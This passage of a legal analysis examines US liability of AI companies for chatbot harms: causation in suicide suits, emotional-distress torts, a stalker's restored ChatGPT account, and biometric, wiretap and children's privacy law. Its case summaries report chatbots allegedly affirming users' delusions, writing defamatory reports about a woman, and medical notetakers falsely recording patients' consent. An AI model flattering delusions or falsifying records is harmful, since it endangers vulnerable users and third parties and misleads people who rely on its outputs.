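The full transcript lets a jury see whether a plan existed before the chatbot discussed it and how the user reacted to particular replies. It can be hard to get. Adam's parents found his conversations by searching his devices, while the complaint by Adams's executor relied on conversations Soelberg had posted on social media. Courts have started to help. In a San Francisco suit by a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly stalked her, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.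 In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, a judge refused to seal the shooter's conversations in their entirety.

Internal safety flags can show what the company knew. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. But the software gave his last photograph a self-harm risk of 0%. That failure supports the claim that the product was defective, but also an argument that OpenAI had no notice of the danger that night. A flag is much stronger evidence of knowledge if an employee saw it. In the stalking case, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI had earlier deactivated the man's account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion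 Through ChatGPT*.

A company's own tests can show that it could have foreseen the harm. The Raines cite OpenAI figures showing that GPT-4o properly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. The gap is good evidence that the single-question test missed how people actually use ChatGPT. The figures don't show how often the model failed ordinary users, because developers tend to choose difficult conversations for such tests.

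Figures about all users are even weaker evidence of what caused one death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate shows that the company knew many users were in danger. But roughly 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so at that rate about 72,000 of 800 million users would die this way each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

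Experts have to address both general causation (whether chatbots can cause suicide or psychosis at all) and specific causation (whether one did so in a particular case). The best evidence of general causation would be studies comparing similar people who did and didn't use a chatbot heavily. The psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026) counted at least ten known suits by the end of 2025, involving seven suicides, but these can't replace such studies because lawyers selected the cases and there is no comparison group. On specific causation, a psychiatrist can study medical records, interview the family and read the transcript for changes in the person's thinking. Judges can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable, and in many injury cases the exclusion ends the suit.

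### Would a different design have changed the outcome?

The plaintiff must show what a safer chatbot would have written, and then what the user would have done after reading it. Both are partly guesses. Even developers can't say precisely why a model wrote a particular sentence, so they can't simply inspect it to learn what a differently trained version would have written. Replies are also partly random, so the same message can get a different one each time.

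Experts can get around some of this by comparing two versions of the model, as they could to prove a defect. They could send Adam's message about wanting someone to stop him 1,000 times each to GPT-4o and a safer model. If GPT-4o discouraged the idea in 600 replies and the safer model in 20, the design clearly affected that reply. But the method works best for one message. After a different answer, Adam would have written something else, so the real transcript can't show how the conversation would have continued. Experts would also need the version he used and whatever it had stored about him. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the plaintiffs depend on the company to preserve it.

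Safeguards outside the model are easier to assess. Suppose OpenAI had alerted parents after ten flagged messages in a week. Lawyers could use the logs to find the date on which Adam passed that number. Jurors would still have to decide what his parents would have done with the alert, but they can judge that much better than the behavior of a neural network. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to emphasize missing alerts and interruptions over the model's tone.

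California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. OpenAI can therefore still blame Adam Raine, his medication or his circumstances. None of the arguments reported from its answer in *Raine* seems to depend on the prohibited defense.

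### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

The closest test of how jurors think about psychological causation involved social media. In November 2025 Judge Kuhl ruled that juries should decide whether the platforms had addicted young users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025). The first trial concerned K.G.M., a 20-year-old who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 and blamed them for her depression and other problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial began.

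On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent, that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and that they had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, 70% of it against Meta and 30% against YouTube. It then added $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, for a total of $6 million.

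Meta had blamed K.G.M.'s difficult home life, much as OpenAI blames Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. The jurors did not have to find that Instagram was the only cause, or even the main one. That is encouraging for chatbot plaintiffs in California, though the verdict does not bind other juries. Meta asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves.

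A chatbot company would struggle to make that argument, because a feed mostly selects what other people have posted and a chatbot writes its own replies. Lawyers for the family of a Florida State University victim already argue that OpenAI creates the content, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. The link between a message and what the user did next is also easier to trace in one private conversation than across years of scrolling. But K.G.M. survived, so her jury never had to consider whether a suicide broke the causal chain. A chatbot's log can also contain evidence for the defense that a feed rarely does, such as each time the chatbot told the user to get help.

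## Can someone recover for emotional harm alone?

People can sometimes recover for emotional harm alone, but mostly when the company did something extreme to a person it knew about. Proving that a chatbot caused months of fear or delusion is not enough. Courts readily award money for distress that accompanies a physical injury, but they are much warier of distress alone, because almost any conduct upsets somebody and one careless act could lead to unlimited claims.

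### Extreme and outrageous conduct

A plaintiff who claims intentional infliction of emotional distress must prove that the defendant intentionally or recklessly caused severe distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, which many courts follow, limits "outrageous" to conduct "beyond all possible bounds of decency." Insults and hard selling don't qualify. A defendant is reckless if it goes ahead despite a high probability of causing severe distress, so the plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone at the company wanted to hurt people.

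Severe distress is the easiest element for some chatbot users to prove. According to Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker, believed he had discovered a theory allowing faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT kept affirming this belief, according to the complaint, and Irwin spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals.

Many states also require that the defendant directed the conduct at the plaintiff, or at least knew that the plaintiff was there. California's Supreme Court applied this requirement in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993). Firestone had sent toxic waste from a tire factory to a landfill, and chemicals reached the wells of families living next to it. To win this claim, the families had to show that Firestone knew about them in particular, not just that the waste might poison somebody.

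A chatbot company is in much the same position as Firestone, because it releases its model to everyone with no particular user in mind. The chatbot's replies are personal, but nobody at the company chose the words or knew who would read them. The company is more likely to be liable once someone tells it about a particular user. If OpenAI's employees read the four notifications about suicide that Paul Hebert says went unanswered, the company was dealing with a person it could identify. A jury would still have to find that ignoring him was outrageous and not just bad customer service.

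The First Amendment also limits these claims. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a church was not liable to a Marine's father for picketing his son's funeral, largely because the church's signs addressed public issues. The ruling is probably of limited help to AI companies, because a chatbot's remarks about a user's own life are usually a private matter.

### The claim that failed in *Garcia*

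Judge Anne Conway dismissed Megan Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress without letting her amend it, but allowed her other claims to proceed.

Conway noted that under Florida law, outrageous conduct typically requires offensive physical contact. She cited an appeals court's statement that obscene comments and verbal invitations to have sex are not enough. All of Sewell Setzer's conversations with the chatbot took place on his phone or other devices. Conway added that even if the conduct was outrageous, Character.AI had directed it at Sewell, and his mother, Garcia, was not present. Garcia said in her complaint that Sewell's parents did not know what the app was really like before he died. In a 1989 Florida case, parents who found out later that someone had sexually abused their daughter lost because they had not been present either.

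If other judges applied the contact requirement strictly, hardly anyone could bring this claim in Florida over a chatbot, since software cannot touch people. The word "typically" leaves room for some exceptions. Garcia's other claims avoided the problem because none requires outrageous conduct or an intended target.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls the dismissal "a tiny victory for the defense" and wishes that Conway had explained why the conduct was not outrageous. He also asks why she distinguished the mother from the son when Garcia was suing on behalf of his estate. The reason is probably Florida's wrongful death statute, under which a person's own injury claim ends if the injury kills them and the family's claim replaces it.

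Garcia lost less from the dismissal because the same Florida statute lets parents of a child who dies recover for their own mental pain through a wrongful death claim, and Conway had allowed that claim to proceed. California juries can compensate a family for lost love and companionship, but not for grief.

### Careless conduct

A claim for negligent infliction of emotional distress requires only carelessness, not outrageous conduct. Courts have therefore added other limits, which vary from state to state:

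| Rule | What the plaintiff must usually show | How it fits chatbot cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impact | The distress came from a physical impact or, in some states, led to a physical injury | Badly, because the user only read or heard words |
| Zone of danger | The defendant put the plaintiff at immediate risk of bodily harm | Possibly, for someone whom a deluded user threatens or attacks |
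| Bystander | The plaintiff saw a close relative being injured | Badly, because relatives usually find the conversations afterward |

The bystander rule can be harsh. In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a car hit a boy while his mother was nearby, and she found him lying in the road moments later. California's Supreme Court rejected her claim because she had not seen or otherwise perceived the accident as it happened. Adam Raine's parents, who found his ChatGPT conversations after he died, would have the same difficulty.

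Florida and California reached opposite results in two cases about a wrong diagnosis. In *R.J. v. Humana of Florida* (1995), a patient lived with a mistaken diagnosis of HIV for about a year and a half. Florida's Supreme Court applied the impact rule and held that the patient could not recover for mental suffering alone, but could still try to show bodily harm from unnecessary treatment. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and asked her to tell her husband, and their marriage broke down. California's Supreme Court let the husband sue for his distress without any physical injury.

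A person who believes a frightening falsehood from a chatbot is in a similar position to the plaintiffs in both cases, so the outcome could depend on where they sue. But California law is now stricter than *Molien* suggests. Later decisions require the defendant to have a duty that comes from the law, the parties' relationship or something the defendant undertook to do. Under *Potter*, there is no general duty to avoid carelessly upsetting people.

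Plaintiffs could also cite the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which allows recovery for serious emotional harm caused by carelessness in an activity or relationship especially likely to cause such harm. Traditional examples include mishandling a corpse and wrongly announcing a death. An app that sells companionship arguably qualifies too, because its service centers on the user's feelings. The argument is weaker for ChatGPT, which people also use for practical tasks such as fixing spreadsheets.

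### Delusion and dependence without injury

These rules leave a gap for people whom a chatbot harms but does not physically injure. Tech Justice Law's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) describes one such person, Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario who had used ChatGPT for emails and work tasks for nearly two years. In May 2025, with no history of mental illness, he developed delusions that he blames on the chatbot. He alleges "devastating financial, reputational, and emotional harm."

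A different rule limits recovery for each of those losses. Strict product liability does not cover the financial losses, and the limits on negligent infliction of emotional distress may exclude the distress. Recovering for damage to reputation usually requires a defamation claim, and a chatbot does not defame a user by flattering him. Irwin's hospital stays strengthen his position, but a court that requires physical impact could reject his claim too.

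Dependence on a chatbot is even harder to fit into these claims. A person who gives up friends for a chatbot may feel content while using it, so there may be no severe distress to prove until the chatbot is gone. Manipulation poses a similar problem, because the person may never notice it.

Courts have good reason to be cautious, because a general duty to avoid distressing hundreds of millions of users would invite suits from people upset by an accurate answer about cancer or by the retirement of a model they liked. But under the present rules, companies pay little or nothing for psychological harm unless someone dies or is physically hurt. A duty that began when a company received a specific, credible report about a person would avoid most of those suits, but it would not help users whom nobody reports.

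### The secret replica and the obsessed user

In the 2024 study's two replica stories, much depends on whom the company targeted and what it knew. In one, MemoryMate+ lets Riley have sex with a digital copy of Alex, a former partner who never agreed to it. Cheong and colleagues expect Alex's claim to succeed because the company misrepresented the most intimate parts of Alex's life without Alex's knowledge, causing severe humiliation. However, their table rates the claim only "maybe".

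Alex has a good argument on the target requirement, because each replica copies a real person and the company built this one from Alex's voice and mannerisms without consent. The study's table also describes the company's intent as bad, and a reckless company can't easily claim that it never thought about the people it was copying.

"Maybe" is still the better rating. The company could argue that it processed whatever Riley supplied and did not know who Alex was, which would matter under *Potter*. It could also argue that it did not mean to cause distress because it expected Alex never to find out, though a jury might well find it reckless about the risk that Alex would. The study describes the company as "disseminating" the replica but also notes that only Riley had access to it, which limits the humiliation. A Florida court might reject the claim because there was no physical contact.

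Riley has a weaker claim for intentional infliction. MemoryMate provided the service Riley asked for, and the study calls the company's intent in that story "unclear". Riley's best evidence is that the company refused the family's request to close the account. After that request, it knew that a particular customer was in trouble. But keeping a contract with an adult who wanted the service is hard to call indecent. Riley also needs this claim less, because self-harm is a physical injury, which allows claims for product liability and ordinary negligence. In the MemoryMate+ story, which involves no self-harm, Riley falls into the same gap as Brooks.

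Riley's relatives would have a weaker claim than Riley because the company did not direct its conduct at them and, under the approach in *Garcia*, their distress at finding out later would not count.

Real plaintiffs have made claims much like Alex's against xAI, whose chatbot Grok has produced sexualized images of real people. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that one woman filed a proposed nationwide class action with claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress, product, privacy and defamation. Newsday reports that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, also sought damages for infliction of emotional distress.

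These plaintiffs have a harder time than Alex proving that the company targeted them, because a Grok user picks the victim and types the request, whereas MemoryMate+ builds sexual copies of real people as its business. They can more easily prove what xAI knew if they reported earlier images and the company then let Grok make more.

### The alleged stalker's ChatGPT account

In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe got a California court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT, at least for a few weeks.

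The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) sets out Doe's allegations. The man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, came to believe that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. When relatives urged him to see a professional, he asked GPT-4o and got the reply that he was a "level 10 in sanity." He also used it to write psychologist-style reports that portrayed Doe as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

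An OpenAI employee restored the man's account in August 2025, the day after the company's software deactivated it. Doe reported him on November 13. OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to act, but did nothing. Police arrested the man in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, but a procedural failure by the state led to an order for his release.

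Doe describes panic attacks, constant fear and thoughts of suicide, but no bodily injury. She is suing for product defects, negligence and unfair competition, including what she calls the unlicensed practice of psychology. She also claims negligent entrustment, which can make someone who lends a car to a drunk driver liable for the crash.

Volokh doubts most of these claims because the harm looks like pure emotional distress. He also thinks the First Amendment may bar negligence claims over what a chatbot writes. He may underestimate the claim based on OpenAI restoring the account, because a person made that decision and it concerned access. The death threats Doe describes might also help her under a zone-of-danger rule, if a court found the danger immediate enough.

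Volokh suggests that Doe could add a claim for negligent defamation, because a plaintiff who proves it can recover for distress without physical injury. ChatGPT may have defamed her as soon as it gave the man a false report about her. OpenAI could also be liable for the copies he sent to others if it should have foreseen that he would send them.

Before any of these claims could be tested, Doe's *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked for an emergency order barring OpenAI from giving the man access to any of its products and requiring it to check whether he had opened new accounts. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on May 6. OpenAI had already suspended it on April 8, the day before Doe sued. Bloomberg Law reported that the company said it first learned of the situation then, which is hard to reconcile with the report Doe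 says she made in November.

The order did not decide whether OpenAI owed Doe anything. It mainly kept the company from reversing its decision, as it had in August. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raises the serious objection that the man was not a party to the case, so nobody was there to defend his right to speak and receive information. A company can close an account whenever its terms allow, but a judge who orders it closed is using government power. OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media.

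St. Clair sought a broader order than Doe's, which affected one man whose account OpenAI had already suspended. She wanted xAI to stop Grok from making any more deepfakes of her, whoever asked for them. In January a federal judge in New York denied her a temporary restraining order but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant the relief she wanted, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

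## Which privacy laws reach AI companies?

State biometric and wiretap laws are the privacy laws most likely to make an AI company pay, because they let individuals sue for a fixed sum without proving their losses. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so federal law protects only particular kinds of information, such as the records that doctors and insurers keep, and leaves the rest to the states. About twenty states have general consumer-privacy laws, but nearly all rely on the government to enforce them. Which law applies also depends on whether the company collected data to train a model, recorded a conversation, or produced an answer that revealed private information about someone.

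### Collecting data for training

Developers train language models largely on text they copy from the web, a practice called scraping. In June 2023 sixteen people sued OpenAI and Microsoft over it (Clarkson Law Firm, *Class Action Complaint*). According to Legal Dive, they sought an injunction on behalf of the companies' users and millions of other people whose information the companies had allegedly taken. They dropped the case within months. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a similar suit in May 2024 because the complaint was far too long and full of policy grievances. Neither case produced a ruling on whether scraping for training invades privacy.

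The main obstacle to privacy claims over scraped pages is that the pages were public. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that scraping pages open to anyone probably does not violate the federal anti-hacking statute. Someone who posts a fact publicly also has a hard time arguing later that it was private. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) suggested that plaintiffs could claim to own their personal information, citing Justice Gorsuch's dissent in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). But no other justice joined that dissent, and the case was about police access to cellphone records.

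The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives Californians the right to see, correct and delete the personal information that larger companies hold about them. They can also limit the use of sensitive information, such as the contents of their messages or details of their sex life. But companies generally don't need an adult's permission to collect data, and the law excludes much of what people have made public. The right to delete has covered only data that a company collected directly from the person, which leaves out scraped data. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that California's governor has signed SB 923, a bill that expands this right.

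California enforces almost all of the CCPA. Individuals can sue only when poor security leads to the theft of certain data, such as a Social Security number, or an email address together with its password. In November 2025 hackers took data about OpenAI's users, and one user sued OpenAI and Mixpanel. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025), the data included names, email addresses, locations and user IDs. Users probably can't sue under the CCPA over this data because it contains no passwords. The user's suit relies partly on common-law duties and an implied contract.

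### Face and voice data in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is much easier for individuals to use. Before a private company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, it must tell them in writing and get a written release. Under the law as amended by *Public Act 103-0769* in 2024, a winning plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher, plus attorneys' fees. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself.

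The 2024 amendment greatly reduced what companies could owe. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court had held that every scan was a separate violation. Suppose an AI photo app scans the faces of 10,000 Illinois users without a release, and each of them uploads 50 pictures:

| | Violations | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every scan | 500,000 | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
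| Counting every person | 10,000 | $10 million | $50 million |

The old totals were maximums, because judges could award less. Under the new rule, a person can recover only once when a company collects the same data by the same method. Disclosing the data to someone else is a separate violation, so an app that also sent the scans to a contractor could owe twice as much.

On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the amendment applies to cases pending when it passed. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, explains that the court treated the amendment as a change to remedies, and Illinois law applies such changes retroactively. Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law, but Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to shrink anyway.

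BIPA excludes photographs, so a developer can violate it by measuring the face in a picture but not just by copying the picture. Clearview AI scraped billions of photos and built a face-recognition service from them. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people in the photos a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. A developer that trains an image generator on the same photos is harder to sue if it never builds a template for each face. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that BIPA does not cover face data that can't identify anyone.

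Meta and an Illinois woman who says the company collects voiceprints also dispute whether its recordings could identify her. The judge let her case continue because that question is unresolved, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. Kimery's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (2026) describes a California plaintiff who lost a voiceprint suit because he had authorized Meta to use his voice data. BIPA leaves less room for that defense because it requires a written release, though the 2024 amendment lets companies get the release by electronic signature.

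To be liable, a company must also have the data. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Samsung because users had not plausibly alleged that it had theirs, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. But *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports a September ruling that encrypted data in Apple's cloud still counts as Apple's, although the judge also broke up one of three classes. AI that runs entirely on a user's phone is therefore less legally risky for its maker than a chatbot that processes photos on company servers. Grok appears to process photos on company servers, and Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes a proposed class action for people who uploaded photos of their faces for it to edit.

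### Recording conversations

The federal Wiretap Act usually allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents. The 1967 California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires everyone's consent. It lets individuals sue for at least $5,000 per violation without proving actual damages, according to the legal blog Privacy World (2025). A company that unlawfully recorded one call from each of 10,000 people could owe $50 million.

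CIPA's wiretapping section doesn't apply to a participant in the conversation, so OpenAI probably doesn't violate it when ChatGPT processes what users type. But users have sued over who else sees their chats. Futurism's *Privacy Who?* describes a suit alleging that OpenAI used tracking tools that sent query topics, email addresses and user IDs to Meta and Google. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports another suit, in which two users say OpenAI misled them because outside companies review conversations.

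#### Is the AI vendor a third party?

Courts disagree about whether AI that one business supplies to another counts as an outsider listening in on conversations. For example, when a vendor's AI takes a restaurant's phone orders, it could be seen as an outsider or as the restaurant's tool, like a tape recorder. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes two tests that courts within the Ninth Circuit use. Under the extension test, the vendor is an outsider only if it used the conversation for its own purposes. Under the capability test, the vendor is an outsider if it could have done so, even if it didn't.

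Plaintiffs have done well under the capability test. In February 2025 Judge Rita Lin applied it in *Ambriz v. Google*, a suit over Google's AI for call centers. The test covers a vendor that is capable of using the data, "regardless of whether or not it actually did so" (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2025). That August Judge Susan Illston took the same approach in a suit against ConverseNow, whose AI took phone orders for Domino's (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). A federal court in San Diego did so in November in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a suit over software that turns customers' calls into searchable transcripts and reports.

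All three rulings came on motions to dismiss, and a plaintiff may need better evidence to win. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse because the evidence showed at most that its chat vendor could read a customer's messages, not that the vendor had read them in transit, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Reading in transit should be easier to prove when AI transcribes a call as it happens, though courts may still have to decide whether software "reads" a conversation that no person sees. *Ambriz* was still at the pleading stage in August 2026, when Google was seeking dismissal of the amended claims. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that callers' consent to another company's policies doesn't cover Google.

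Federal law has been less helpful to plaintiffs. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, in which a caller to a dental clinic sued only under the Wiretap Act. The clinic's phone provider, RingCentral, used AI to transcribe calls and judge callers' moods. In January 2026 an Illinois federal judge dismissed the claim because the act exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business, and the judge considered AI analysis essential to RingCentral's service. Under that reasoning, companies that make AI central to their product are better protected than those that add it for advertising.

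#### Newer targets

*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a complaint by a woman who phoned Chipotle and gave her credit-card number to a voice agent made by SoundHound. She heard that the call would be recorded, but not that a separate AI company was listening. To argue that SoundHound was more than Chipotle's tool, she quotes its privacy policy, which states that the company uses conversations to improve its services.

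The other complaint targets Granola, an AI notetaker that captures a meeting through one user's microphone and speakers. Granola allegedly advertises that other participants won't know it is there, which makes it hard to argue that they consented. The user who switched it on did consent, which would normally satisfy federal law. The plaintiff relies on an exception for recordings made to commit another crime or tort, and argues that breaking California's law counts.

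Farley and Saladrigas also describe suits over AI that records medical appointments. Patients allege that the AI falsely wrote in its notes that they had agreed to be recorded.

Companies have had some success too. A federal judge granted summary judgment to Papa John's and its call-center company, according to *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (California Courts Newsroom, 2026). The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) advises other defendants to check early whether their call centers use any landlines or cellular equipment, since the defense depends on the kind of phone at the company's end. That defense would not cover a notetaker in a video meeting. With SB 690, California's legislature has also limited private suits, but only those under CIPA provisions on devices that log whom people contact. The new law does not affect wiretapping and eavesdropping claims against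 chatbots (Nixon Peabody, 2026).

### Concrete harm

Federal courts can decide a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury, not just a violation of the law. The leading privacy decision is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 whose reports went to businesses had standing to sue over that label. The other 6,332 did not, because the false label had stayed in the bureau's files. Someone whose secrets a model has memorized but never revealed would probably face the same objection.

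In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to website tracking in *Popa v. Microsoft*. It found no concrete harm because the tracking had not collected anything embarrassing, invasive or otherwise private. Aiello (2025), in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, argues that *Popa* undermines claims based on what an AI vendor could do with data. "Collapse" is too strong, because *Valencia* adopted the capability test three months after *Popa*. That test addresses whether the vendor is an outsider, which is a separate question from whether the plaintiff was harmed, the issue in *Popa*. Secretly listening to a phone call is also much closer to traditional eavesdropping than recording someone's clicks is. The *Lisota* judge found standing for that reason before rejecting the claim.

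The objection did succeed in *Thele v. Google*. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had switched on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, which let the AI analyze their private messages. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the case because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed. They also lacked standing to seek an injunction because they could turn the features off. They have since amended their complaint.

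State courts can be more lenient about standing. Bleicher and Landis suggest this is probably why the SoundHound plaintiff sued in a California court and left out the federal claim. If a company moves such a case to federal court and then shows that the plaintiff lacks standing, the judge normally has to send it back to state court.

### What an AI reveals or invents

When a chatbot's answer invades someone's privacy, the victim usually has to rely on four torts that the legal scholar William Prosser identified in 1960:

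| Tort | What the plaintiff must show | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion upon seclusion | A deliberate, highly offensive intrusion into something private | A hidden notetaker |
| Public disclosure of private facts | Wide publicity for a true, private fact of no legitimate public concern, in a way that is highly offensive | A leaked home address |
| False light | Wide publicity for a highly offensive false impression, with fault | An invented affair |
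| Appropriation | Use of a person's name or likeness for the defendant's benefit | A cloned voice |

The leaked address is a poor fit for a disclosure claim, which generally requires that the information reach the public at large. A chatbot usually answers one person. Home addresses also appear in property records, so courts often don't treat them as private. A woman hiding from a violent former partner would have a better argument that her address was private, but she would still have to show publicity. In California she might do better by asking the company to delete the address. Since 2025 the CCPA has specified that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of producing it. If the company refuses, she can complain to the state but can't sue under the CCPA.

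A made-up story about an affair can't be a disclosure of private facts, because that tort covers only true information. False light fits better, but it also requires the story to reach the public at large, and courts in Florida, Texas and New York don't recognize the tort. Defamation is usually the better claim, since it requires only one reader other than the person described.

Appropriation fits a cloned voice well. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit let the singer Bette Midler sue after Ford's advertising agency hired someone to imitate her in a commercial. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue claims under the state's likeness law against Lovo, which allegedly sold AI copies of their voices. The plaintiff has to show that the company itself used the voice, which is harder when a user uploads the recording and chooses what the clone will say.

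### Children's data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to others that actually know a user is under 13. Families can't sue under it, because Congress left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and the states. But in *Jones v. Google* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the act does not block state-law claims over the same conduct.

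The October 2026 class action against OpenAI relies on state law. According to *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026), the case involves a 12-year-old girl and her 16-year-old brother. The girl first asked ChatGPT about homework and dinner, then sent it selfies because she was worried about acne. Her brother asked for relationship advice and uploaded photos of himself. The federal act would not protect the brother, and OpenAI could argue that it didn't know the girl's age, since its terms ban children under 13.

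The plaintiffs avoid both problems by challenging the terms of use. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), they rely on a California statute that bars minors from making contracts about personal property they don't immediately possess or control. They argue that such contracts are void from the start, so OpenAI never had permission to use the data and can't enforce its arbitration clause. They also cite a provision under which a child's statement that a parent agreed does not count as consent. The proposed class covers everyone in the United States who, since November 2022, clicked "Continue" before turning 18 and then used ChatGPT.

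This theory suits a class action because all the children clicked the same button, but it requires a court to treat a child's messages as property. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2014), Judge Seeborg rejected a similar argument from minors whose names and pictures Facebook had used alongside ads, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed. OpenAI can also point out that the children got something useful in return for their data.

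The plaintiffs want a share of OpenAI, or its cash value, in proportion to the data each child supplied. They compare the company to someone who steals grapes to make wine and should have to pay for the wine. The Clearview deal shows that a settlement can include a stake in the company, but a judge imposing one would need a way to work out how much one child's chats added to a model trained on most of the web. No ruling in the case had been reported as of early December 2026. Some of the attorneys general suing OpenAI have raised similar complaints about children's data.

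### Argumenta and MemoryMate

Cheong and colleagues use the story of Argumenta, the community-trained writing tool in their 2024 study, to argue that someone who posts in a community has not necessarily agreed to let a company train AI on the posts. That is reasonable, but the state would normally have to seek the remedy under the CCPA. They also mention BIPA, which would not apply to text. The best claim for people whose private information the tool spreads is disclosure of private facts, since the tool's output can reach a whole community. However, the members who post that output are easier to sue than the company.

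In the two replica stories, Alex, the former partner whom the company copied, has the best privacy claim. Riley asked for the service. Alex's rights depend heavily on location:

- In Illinois, Alex can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 if the company extracted a voiceprint or face scan without a release. The company could reply that its model imitates Alex's voice but can't identify it. Courts also ask whether the conduct took place mainly in Illinois, so living there may not be enough.
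- In California, Alex can demand that the company delete the data, but can sue under the CCPA only after certain data breaches.
- In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the biometric law, though that can be expensive for a company. Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion in 2024.
- In Washington, a 2023 health-data law covers biometric data and lets individuals sue, but only over harm to their business or property. Humiliation would not count.

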